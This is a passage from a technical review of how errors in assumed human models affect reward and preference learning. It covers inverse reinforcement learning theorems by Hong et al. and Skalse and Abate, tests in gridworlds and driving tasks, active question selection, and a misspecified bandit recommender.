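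The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot response to another, over 43,834 pairs. A utility function fitted to each persona then generated the answers for training. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned weights and the true average from 63 to 41 degrees. It disagreed with the average preference 8.2% of the time, against 11.6% for the standard learner. When the variance between personas was raised twelvefold, these rates rose to 11.2% and 18.2%.

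The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violation of it. But each persona followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the test covers differences in taste and does not cover individuals whose errors take another form.

Aiyer and Shao avoid the symmetry assumption by asking the same person about the same pair several times. The learner uses the repeated answers to estimate how strongly that person prefers one option, then averages these strengths over people. The number of repetitions it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility it must detect. Existing data seldom contain such repeats. In one dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

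The method also depends more on the user model than the sign estimator does, because it takes each person's β as known and uses it to convert log-odds into utility. If everyone chose wrongly 10% of the time on every pair, each person would appear to have a preference of strength ln 9/β on every pair, however strong their actual preferences were. Averaging would then amount to a majority vote, and the learner would again choose the option that 30% of users detest.

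## Inferring goals from behaviour: theorems and their tests

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions in a multi-step task, such as driving a car. Because the same action can serve different goals, the learner needs a user model that covers both how the person plans and how they err.

A user model can be wrong in more ways when the learner infers goals from behaviour than when it learns from comparisons. The learner may misjudge how far ahead the user looks, or what the user believes each action will do. Two groups of theorists have studied how much such mistakes matter, and their conclusions seem at first to contradict each other.

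### A small error in the worst place

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly right user model guarantees a nearly right reward. Their learner uses maximum likelihood to estimate the parameters θ of a reward function. They measure the user model's error by the KL divergence between the user's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the estimated and true θ.

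The first theorem is a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible user who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, in every situation and for every reward, but whose true θ is at least half the width of the candidate range away from the learner's estimate.

The proof starts from the observed actions and picks a true reward far from the one the learner will infer from them. It then defines a very narrow range around each observed action and assumes that a user with this true reward is most likely to choose actions inside those ranges. Outside the ranges, and for every other reward, the user follows the learner's assumed model almost exactly. The learner's model doesn't include this preference, so the learner interprets the observed actions in the ordinary way and infers the wrong reward. The overall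 change in behaviour is tiny because the ranges can be as narrow as necessary.

In an example from the same work, the user picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r(a) = a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ),

which favours low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. The learner sees a single number close to 1 and infers that θ is about 1. In fact θ is almost 0, but users with a θ that low have an odd habit. They favour a slice around the observed number a billion times more strongly than the assumed model predicts. If the slice is a trillionth wide, the divergence between the real and assumed behaviour is only about 0.01.

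Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. In the example, even a user with the odd habit picks a number inside the slice only about six times in ten thousand. Over many choices, nearly all of the user's picks would be ordinary, and the learner would correctly infer a low θ. In the theorem, the user is also chosen after the data are known, so a new set of observations would need a new user with different habits.

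### A bound on the reward error

The second theorem of Hong and colleagues gives a guarantee for better-behaved users:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · divergence.

The expectation is over the datasets the user might produce. The divergence compares the user's real and assumed behaviour for the true reward only, averaged over the situations the user encounters.

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve therefore has at most one peak, and moving a distance d from the peak lowers the log-probability by at least c·d²/2. A large c means the user's actions distinguish sharply between rewards.

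With unlimited data, the learner's estimate maximises the average log-likelihood under its assumed model. The true reward has a lower average log-likelihood, but by no more than the divergence, because no model predicts the user's actions better on average than the actions' real probabilities do. If the estimate and the true reward are a distance d apart, then c·d²/2 ≤ divergence, which rearranges to the bound. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the user and the assumed model, though this argument needs it only for the assumed model.

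A constant-error user chooses between an option worth θ = 3 and one worth nothing, and errs 10% of the time. The learner assumes a Boltzmann user with β = 1 and considers values of θ from −3 to 3. This model predicts a 4.7% error rate at the true θ, which gives a divergence of 0.0235. The smallest curvature in the range is c = 0.045, so the squared error can be at most 1.04. The learner's estimate converges to ln 9 ≈ 2.20, with a squared error of 0.65.

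Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple case in a grid of nine cells, where moving up from the central cell leads to a reward of θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is therefore the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A user who moves up could have either a low or a high θ, so a learner can infer a high value when the true one is low, or the reverse.

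Hong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward, and this bound falls as the user model improves. The error itself could still rise at some steps while staying below the bound, so the theorem is slightly weaker than their conclusion that refining the user model steadily improves the learned reward.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested which of the two theorems better describes natural biases. They began with three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells, each containing lava, a goal worth θ = 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner knew everything except θ and assumed that the user plans correctly, with some noise.

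One simulated user underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal along dangerous routes. Another was myopic and preferred the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error rose without sudden jumps as real behaviour diverged from assumed behaviour. The size of the bias predicted the error less well. In one gridworld, the same mistake about slipping caused a much larger reward error than in the others, but it also changed the user's behaviour more.

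The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

Ten people then played a version with simplified controls. Hong and colleagues trained a program on the pooled games to imitate the players, and used it as the user. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The learner's assumed model started as a near-perfect player and moved step by step towards the imitation, and the reward error fell as it got closer.

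This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. Each step moved the assumed model directly towards the correct one, whereas a researcher improving a model by guesswork might fix one bias and introduce another. The imitating program averages over ten players, so it leaves out the differences between them, and it also leaves out anything it failed to learn. The learner had to infer only one number in each of these experiments, so a wrong user model had few ways to distort the result.

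### Which users an assumed model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked a different question: for a given assumed model, which real users still lead to the right conclusion? They treat a user model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The user's real model g turns the true reward R* into observed behaviour. A learner with assumed model f and unlimited data then finds some reward R_H that would explain this behaviour:

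f(R_H) = g(R*).

The assumed model f is robust to g if every reward the learner could find in this way is equivalent to the true one. To exclude awkward cases, the definition also requires that f and g differ, that f lead to an equivalent reward when it is the right model, and that g never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two rewards are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a task is too complex for anyone to compute the optimal policy.

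They applied the definition to the three most common assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning. The first, that the user acts optimally, tolerates no error. Under this model, each set of rewards with the same optimal policies predicts a different behaviour, so a user who departs from the prediction in any way matches either a different set of rewards or none.

The second model assumes that the user is Boltzmann, with the probability of each action depending on the total future reward it leads to. This model recovers the right optimal policies from any user who takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. Under the stricter standard, the only error it tolerates is a wrong β.

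An example shows the difference between the standards. Suppose a user chooses among options A, B and C, worth 0, 1 and 5, and picks C 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers values of 0, 0 and 2.89. It correctly ranks C first but rates A and B as equal, so it would be no help if C sold out.

The third assumption is maximum causal entropy, in which the user maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) motivate it with a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes. The traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would add more time than the faster route saves. Under the stricter standard, this model is robust only to a wrong weight on the bonus. Under the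 weaker standard, it is also robust to some other kinds of user, but Skalse and Abate found no simple description of them. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) place its robustness between that of the optimal and Boltzmann models.

All three models fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor (the weight the user gives to reward one step later) or the wrong dynamics (the probabilities of where each action leads). Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily and can seldom check which one a user uses.

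### Nearly right is not enough in the worst case

The 2022 analysis gives only two results, equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a nearly right discount factor does not guarantee a nearly right ranking of policies. They had earlier expected that it would lead to one, but had left the question open.

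The follow-up uses a distance called STARC to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, about 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. If the learner assumes a discount factor or dynamics that are even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. A wrong β causes no error on this measure, because it only rescales the reward.

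A grid example shows the problem with dynamics. Suppose the user is on a slippery grid, where a move to the right goes right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give 1 point on average, so they encourage the same behaviour on this grid. If every move went as intended, moving right would earn 1 point under the first reward function but lose 1 under the second.

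Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous user model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to every small change in behaviour. A user who prefers A to B very slightly behaves almost like one who prefers B to A very slightly, so a tiny change in behaviour can make the learner mistake one preference for the other. Excluding rewards that are close to zero everywhere does not solve this, because adding the same large constant to every reward makes the rewards large without changing the user's preferences.

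A learner that assumes the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model can tolerate some mismatch with the user's actual behaviour. The learned reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one if and only if, for each true reward, the user behaves as the assumed model would with some reward within ε of it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a similar condition, that one nearby reward explains the user's behaviour in every environment the learner might use. A wrong β satisfies this condition if the rescaled reward stays within the range the learner considers. The loss in the user's performance, as measured by the learner's own model, then grows at most with the square of the relative error in β, so doubling the error from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound.

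### How both results can hold

For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues derived a bound on the divergence between real and assumed behaviour:

divergence ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* is the user's. Combined with their second theorem, it means that the reward error vanishes as the assumed discount factor approaches the right one. Skalse and Abate, on the other hand, say that no discount error is small enough to be safe.

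A three-state task that Skalse and Abate use to explain their theorem shows how both can be true. The user can go straight from the start to the finish for no reward, or take a detour through a middle state. Suppose the first step of the detour earns 0.905 and the second earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.905 − 0.9 = 0.005, so a Boltzmann user takes it slightly more than half the time.

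Suppose the learner knows the reward for the second step but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. To explain the same slight preference, it infers a first-step reward of 0.895. This is a good estimate by Hong and colleagues' measure, because it is off by only 0.01, the same as the error in the discount factor. But with the user's real discount factor, the inferred reward makes the detour worth 0.895 − 0.9 = −0.005, so the direct route ranks first. Because there are only two routes, the ranking is completely reversed, and the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible.

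Reducing the discount error to 0.001 would make this user safe, but a user who values the detour at 0.0005 would then have the same problem. For any user with a definite preference, a small enough discount error is harmless in this task, but no single error is small enough for all users.

The example also shows how much the apparent size of an error depends on the unit of measurement. This user loses only 0.005 by taking the wrong route. STARC measures that loss relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, which here is also 0.005, so the wrong route counts as a total failure.

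The problem is worse if the learner does not know the second-step reward, r₂, either, because infinitely many pairs of rewards then explain the user's behaviour equally well. With the user's real discount factor, the inferred value of the detour is 0.005 + 0.01·r₂, which can be any number. Hong and colleagues regard such ambiguity as a separate issue and exclude it by assuming that one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption.

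| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | Limited in size, with a single best fit | Usually any reward, with many fitting equally well |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Type of guarantee | For the user's true reward, averaged over datasets | For every possible true reward |

Skalse and Abate argue convincingly against using the distance between parameters to measure how much two reward functions differ. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing any preference. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but imply opposite preferences. They also criticise log-concavity as an obscure condition that Hong and colleagues do not show holds in typical tasks.

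They acknowledge, however, that their worst-case standard is very demanding. A user model that works well for nearly all rewards still fails if it works badly for one. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. In the extreme case where only one transition in the task carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

Hong and colleagues' bound is reassuring in principle but far too loose to be useful numerically. In their gridworlds, with five actions, a reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 500 for a user whose real discount factor is 0.97. The candidates for θ ran from 1 to 4, so the squared reward error could never exceed 9. The practical evidence that small discount errors are tolerable therefore comes from the experiments, all of which had very few unknowns. A learner with a flexible reward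 function, such as a neural network, leaves much more room for the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe.

### What it is worth to know the user's irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared two learners on the same simulated users. One used the correct model of each user's irrationality, and the other modelled every user as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The difference in their performance measures how much the wrong user model harms inference.

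Chan and colleagues ran the users in 20 small random environments with ten states each. The users departed from rational planning. Some were too optimistic or overestimated their control over chance events, some disliked losses more than they liked gains, and others were short-sighted. The learners started with 64 candidate rewards and scored well if they assigned a high probability to the true one.

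A learner that wrongly assumed a Boltzmann user could score worse than if it had ignored the user's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. The wrong assumption affected the score much more than the type of user did when the learner had the right model for each. Confident mistakes worsen the score severely, so a poor score does not necessarily mean that a robot acting on those beliefs would behave worse than one that had learned nothing. Chan and colleagues also found that a wrong user model did a lot of harm in a driving simulator.

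Their example of a myopic user shows how the damage arises. In a small gridworld with one reward at the top and another at the bottom, the user heads for the bottom one because they can plan at most four steps ahead and the top one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes a far-sighted Boltzmann user infers that the user compared both rewards and found the bottom one at least nearly as good. But the user never considered the top reward, so their choice is not evidence of how much they value it.

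In the driving simulator, a learner that knew about a driver's myopia could infer more from a myopic driver than from one who planned further ahead. The learner had to identify which of four reward functions a driver had by watching the driver merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward, so the learner gained almost no information. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed. With the three-step driver, the learner gained about half the information it needed to identify the reward with certainty.

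Chan and colleagues also tested learners whose user models were only roughly right. In many cases, a learner given the correct type of irrationality but the wrong value for its strength still did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann user. The same was true of a learner that modelled the user as having a short planning horizon when the user had a low discount factor, and vice versa. The candidate rewards were again simple, with at most three unknown numbers in the random environments. Within that limit, these results support Hong and colleagues' view that an approximate user model is worth having.

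### Wrong assumptions about the user's options

Freedman and colleagues worked out which mistakes about a user's options do the most harm. They simulated users who demonstrated routes through four gridworlds with lava. Each user picked the best route from a random set of options, and the learner assumed a different set. They sorted the cases by how the two sets overlapped and whether the best route in either set was open to the user. Regret here again means the loss caused by the mismatch.

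| Learner's assumed options | Best route open to the user? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

As long as the user can choose the best route, mistakes about the other options hardly matter on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the user would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. This is why the figures in the first two rows are exact opposites. So when every pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version, the average regret is zero.

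The last row contains the cases in which the learner infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose the user has only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The learner's assumed set of options leaves out the other bad route and includes several shorter ones with less lava, which the user couldn't actually take. The user's choice is the worst in that set, so the learner infers that they like long routes and lava. In the row above, the assumed set includes everything the user could really choose, so the learner can infer from the even worse route the user rejected that they were avoiding something.

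Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. The average regret of 2.06 depends heavily on a few extreme cases, including one of 24.7, and the median was zero in every row. These averages come from randomly drawn options, and real people's blind spots are not random. In a separate test, the user considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This extra option led to a regret of 0.67, even though the learner had erred in the recommended direction.

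A learner can also be wrong about what the user knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that records of real decisions, for example in healthcare, often leave out information the decision-maker had. A nearly optimal decision can then look poor, and a standard learner may infer a misleading reward from it. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for behaviour that the learner would otherwise attribute to error or unusual goals.

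## Learners that choose their own questions

A learner that picks its own questions usually needs fewer of them. But Tang, Sloman and Kaski point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) that an error in the user model can then bias the data the learner collects as well as the conclusions it draws from them.

### How a wrong model picks poor questions

Many active learners ask the question with the highest expected information gain. The learner calculates how far each possible answer would move its beliefs, then averages these amounts, weighting each by the answer's probability under its assumed model.

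Suppose two equally likely hypotheses agree on the size of the reward gap between two options but disagree on which option is better. If the learner expects a wrong answer with probability q, its expected gain in bits is

gain = 1 + q·log₂ q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q).

The gain is 1 bit if the user never errs and 0 if the user guesses. The table shows two learners' expected gains from the same questions.

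| Reward gap | Learner that assumes 15% errors | Learner that assumes a Boltzmann user, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 0.39 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 0.39 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 0.39 bits | 0.94 bits |

The learner that assumes a constant error rate treats a near-tie the same as a clear preference. If the user is really a Boltzmann user with β = 1, a question about a gap of 0.1 gives almost no information, but the learner's noise model gives it no reason to avoid asking. The learner also updates incorrectly on the answer, because it multiplies the odds by 5.67 whatever the gap.

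In the reverse mismatch, the learner assumes a Boltzmann user and avoids close pairs, but the user has a constant error rate. With ε = 10%, an answer provides 0.53 bits whether the pair is close or clear. The learner therefore skips useful close pairs and overestimates the information from clear ones.

### Asking about the largest possible regret

Wilde and colleagues chose questions by regret instead of information gain. They argue that different weights often lead a robot to the same path, so a learner that tries to pin down the weights can waste questions on distinctions that never affect behaviour. Their learner assumes that the user picks the better path 85% of the time, and it works as follows:

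1. The learner draws a set of candidate weights at random and plans the best path for each candidate.
2. For every two candidates, it calculates how much worse each one's path would be if the other one's weights were the user's true weights, and adds the two regrets.
3. It multiplies this sum by the current probabilities of both candidates, and shows the user the two paths with the highest product.
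4. After the answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the user's choice by 0.85, and of every candidate that disagrees by 0.15.
5. After the last question, it averages the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and plans a path with the average.

The user model affects the choice of question only through the probabilities in step 3. Suppose one pair of candidates has a combined regret of 1.0, but an earlier answer contradicted one of the two. Another pair has a combined regret of only 0.3, but no answer has contradicted either candidate. With an assumed accuracy of 85%, the contradiction reduces the first pair's score to 1.0 × 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18, so the learner asks about the second pair. With an assumed accuracy of 60%, the first pair would score 0.67, and the learner would ask about it instead. Information gain depends more directly on the user model,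 because it also uses the model to predict how reliable the next answer will be.

Wilde and colleagues simulated a Boltzmann user, a model they took from an existing method that chooses questions by how much they reveal about the weights. This method, which they call Entropy, was therefore tested on the kind of user it was designed for, while the regret learner had the wrong noise model.

They compared the two methods on three tasks. In Driver, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and four features describe the car's behaviour: heading, position in the lane, speed and distance to the other vehicle. Extended Driver adds features such as acceleration and minimum speed. In Mobile, a robot crosses a building in which the user has marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. This task has 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time.

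Mobile follows earlier work on industrial robots by Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (2020). The earlier learner treated every answer as correct and permanently discarded all weights inconsistent with it, so a single mistake could rule out the user's true preferences. Assuming that answers are 85% accurate avoids this, because later answers can raise a candidate's probability again.

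Each run in the comparison lasted ten questions. Wilde and colleagues report 200 repetitions for each of "the two experiments", apparently the two driving tasks, and give no separate number for Mobile. They scored behaviour by the relative extra cost of the learned path, calculated with the user's true weights.

| | Driver | Extended Driver | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after ten questions | About equal | Regret better | Regret better |
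| Simulated answers that were right, Regret | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Simulated answers that were right, Entropy | 84% | 92% | 99% |

On Driver, Regret learned faster between the second and eighth questions, and Entropy was slightly ahead over the last two. On Extended Driver, Entropy made little progress after the sixth question and ended with a median extra cost of about 5%, while three quarters of the Regret runs were close to zero by the eighth. On Mobile, nearly all Regret runs found the best path within five questions. Entropy's median error also reached zero, but its average stayed at about 15% because some runs had large errors.

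### What the comparison leaves open

A learner with the wrong noise model thus matched or beat a learner with the right one. But the two learners also chose their questions by different rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much, if at all, the wrong model hurt the regret learner. To measure that, Wilde and colleagues would have needed to test a version of the regret learner that updates its beliefs with the Boltzmann formula.

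The two methods also chose their questions from different pools on the driving tasks. Entropy chose among 500,000 pairs of random paths, and Regret among 40,000 pairs of paths that were each optimal for some weights. Wilde and colleagues say that Entropy did no better when they gave it optimal paths, so the difference in pools probably does not explain the result.

The regret rule also makes this an easy test of robustness to a wrong noise model. It favours pairs of paths that differ greatly in cost, and on such pairs a Boltzmann user rarely errs, much like a constant-error user with a low error rate. The learner's main mistake on Driver was assuming too high an error rate. An answer that is right 94% of the time warrants odds of about 16 to 1, but the learner used 5.67 to 1. Overestimating the error rate slows learning but does not make the learner assign high probability to a false conclusion.

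Trusting answers about near-ties is the more dangerous mistake, and it becomes more likely as the learner runs out of clear questions. On Driver, the simulated user's average accuracy dipped at the fourth, eighth and tenth questions because the paths shown were very similar. Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that learning was nearly finished. A longer run would contain more such questions and be a harder test.

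On Mobile, 99% of the answers were right, so noise could have had little effect on either method. Regret's advantage there probably comes from limiting its questions to differences that change the robot's path.

### Which error predicts behaviour on new tasks

On Driver, Entropy found weights closer to the user's, yet its paths were no better. Wilde and colleagues therefore tested whether weight error or behaviour error better predicts how well a robot behaves in situations it did not encounter while learning. They drew 40 random sets of user weights and generated 200 estimates of each. For every estimate, they measured the weight error, defined as (1 − alignment)/2, and the behaviour error in both the training scenario and the test scenarios. On Driver, they made five test scenarios by changing the other car's starting position.

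| Correlation with behaviour error in the test scenarios | Driver | Extended Driver | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour error in training | 0.92 | 0.80 | None |
| Weight error | 0.28 | 0.27 | None |

Estimates with a weight error below 0.01 gave the best path in every test scenario. Above that level, test errors varied widely, so weight error was not informative. A histogram of 3,000 random weights on Driver helps explain why. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the behaviour errors fell into a few clusters because many different weights produce nearly the same drive.

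Neither measure worked on Mobile, because its features are local. Each feature records whether the robot passes through a particular area, so a route across one side of the building doesn't show how the user feels about areas on the other side. On a task like this, a mismatch test has to measure regret on all the routes that matter.

### Noise that depends on the questions

A user's error rate can depend on the questions the learner asks. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* describes a learner that asks which of two drives a person prefers and which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for the preference. In a pilot study with a few people, the estimated β for the comparisons was 1.6 when the learner asked only for comparisons and 5.65 when it also asked about features. For a reward gap of 0.5, these values correspond to error rates of 31% and 6%.

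The study offers two reasons. The learner that asks about features tends to show drives that differ in only a few respects, which may make them easier to compare, and most participants felt that naming the feature helped. Either way, a designer who estimates β with one set of questions and then changes the rule for choosing questions may have the wrong β for the same people.

In those simulations, a wrong β for the feature answers never made this learner much worse than one that asks only for comparisons. But the comparisons were error-free, so the learner always had reliable evidence to weigh against misleading feature answers.

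A more accurate user model can make an active learner worse. In another simulation, users could reply "I don't know" when no feature stood out. After 40 questions, allowing this reply had raised the probability the learner gave to the true reward from 0.012 to 0.016. When the learner also picked its questions using a correct model of when users would give this reply, the probability fell to 0.003. The study suggests that the selection rule, which picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards, works badly with this user model. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions with a single true reward function, so they don't show how often a more accurate model hurts an active learner.

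### A wrong model of what people value

Wilde and colleagues gave their learner the right features and the wrong noise. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied the opposite case, in which the noise formula is right and the preference function is wrong. Their simulated user accepts or rejects gambles, each with a probability p of winning an amount G and otherwise losing an amount L. The learner assumes expected utility theory, in which a gamble has the value

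V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·L^α,

and it has to estimate α. The user follows cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices better. This theory distorts the probabilities with a function w and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion factor Λ:

V = w(p)·G^α − w(1 − p)·Λ·L^α.

In both cases the chance of accepting is a logistic function of V. For a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $10, the learner's formula gives V = 0 for every α, so the learner always predicts a 50% chance of acceptance. With typical settings from the simulation (α = 0.5, Λ = 1.5 and a moderate distortion of probabilities), the user accepts about 33% of the time, and the learner can't account for this however much data it collects about α.

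Sloman and colleagues compared a learner that chose questions by information gain with one that asked random questions, in 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each. They scored each learner by how well it predicted the user's answers to all 200 gambles in the pool. When the user followed expected utility theory, both learners reached the same accuracy, but the information-gain learner reached it faster. When the user followed prospect theory, the information-gain learner ended up less accurate than the random one.

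The same thing happens when a learner fits a straight line to a curve. Random questions cover the whole range, so the line is a fair compromise across it. If the learner concentrates its questions on part of the range, the line fits badly elsewhere. Concentrating does no harm if the learner fits the right kind of curve, because the points it has sampled also determine the curve outside that part.

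In Sloman and colleagues' experiments with fitted lines and curves, the bias grew with the degree of misspecification. They had expected a worse model to do more harm by leading the learner to worse questions, but that can't explain this result, because the most informative sequence of questions in this setting doesn't depend on the answers. The learner asks the same questions however wrong its model is, and a worse model extrapolates worse from the same unrepresentative sample. In the gamble experiment, where the answers do affect the questions, the bias also tended to grow with misspecification, though the relationship was weaker.

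One remedy tested was to assume more noise than there is. In the experiments with lines and curves, raising the assumed standard deviation tenfold removed the bias. The bias fell almost as much when the learner assumed this extra noise but used the questions it would have asked under the original assumption, so the benefit came almost entirely from wider predictions rather than better questions. Assuming a tenth of the true β also reduced the bias in the gamble experiment. In a further test with yes-or-no answers, assuming extra noise reduced the bias but did not remove it.

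Part of this improvement may come from the scoring. Sloman and colleagues measure error by the log-likelihood of the user's answers, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. With normally distributed noise, a learner that assumes ten times the standard deviation is penalised only a hundredth as much for the same squared error. Its best guess could be just as wrong as before, and a robot that planned with that guess would then behave no better. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming extra noise also makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each answer.

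### Moral preferences that are noisy, complex or changing

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, asked when questions chosen by the learner stop being better than random ones. Their motivating case is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney, given features such as years on the waiting list and expected life gained. In an earlier study of such decisions, people were shown the same pairs of patients repeatedly, and on certain pairs they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time.

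Keswani and colleagues simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, and fitted a linear model to the answers. One active learner chose the pair closest to its current decision boundary, where its prediction was least certain. The other was Bayesian and chose pairs by information gain. The researchers scored each learner on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the scores over 50 simulated people per setting.

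Whether the active learners outperformed random questions depended heavily on the form of the noise. When random noise affected the person's comparison of the two patients, so that close calls produced more errors, the Bayesian learner kept its advantage even at high noise, while the other active learner lost its advantage as the noise grew. When the person's weights varied from one question to the next, both active learners failed to beat random questions at nearly every noise level.

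They also simulated people whose preferences a linear model cannot represent:

- Some decided by if-then rules, for instance favouring any patient over 50 without regard to exact age. With few features, both active learners did no better than random questions and sometimes worse.
- Others let features interact, so that dependents counted for more when the patient was young. Active questions still helped if there were few interactions.
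- Others used features that the learner could not see. The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage of active questions became.

The worst results came from people who changed their minds partway through. With five features, the Bayesian learner was generally doing better than random questions again within about 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active learners often did the same as or worse than random questions for the rest of the session. Outdated answers hurt an active learner both by staying in its data and by influencing its next questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring early answers or giving them less weight, but this requires knowing in advance that people are likely to change their minds.

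These results compare active questions with random ones asked by a learner with the same wrong model, so they measure how much of the benefit of active questioning remains when the model is wrong. A learner with the right model might have done much better with either kind of question. But the comparison with random questions is the relevant one for a designer who has only a linear model.

### A recommender that never discovers its mistake

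The failures so far are gradual, but Yang, Sen and Sanghavi (2023) proved in *Contextual Set Selection Under Human Feedback With Model Misspecification* that a tiny error in the model can cause a large and permanent loss. They studied bandit algorithms, which learn while serving the user, so they must balance trying new options against using the best known ones. In each round, the algorithm shows the user a set of options, such as films or advertisements, and observes a score for each one.

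A popular method called C2UCB assumes that an option's expected score is a weighted sum of its features. It estimates the weights, adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's predicted score, and shows the options with the highest totals. It is close to optimal when that assumption holds.

Their counterexample has two features with true weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and scores that differ from the weighted sum by at most 0.01. In the first half of the rounds, all options in a round are identical, so the algorithm cannot choose badly. The options' features alternate between (0.01, 0) in one round and (0, 0.01) in the next. The weighted sums are 0.005 and −0.005, but the departures change the scores to −0.005 and 0.005. After enough rounds, the algorithm estimates the weights as about −0.5 and 0.5, with both signs wrong.

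In the second half, the algorithm can choose between two kinds of option:

| Features | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | about −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | about 0 | 0 |

The algorithm shows only options of the second kind and loses 0.5 points per option in every round. These options score 0, as it predicted, so the scores do not correct its weights. With a smaller departure from the model, the algorithm takes more rounds to converge on the wrong weights, but the loss per round is no smaller. The lowest loss that any algorithm can guarantee, however, shrinks in proportion to the departure.

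Showing the first kind of option even once would reveal a score of 0.5 where the algorithm predicted −0.5. Sloman and colleagues recommend including some exploratory questions for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues instead add an allowance for the model's possible error to the bonus, which keeps good options from looking worse than they are. If the error's size is unknown, their method runs several versions with different allowances and drops any whose results fall short of its guarantee.

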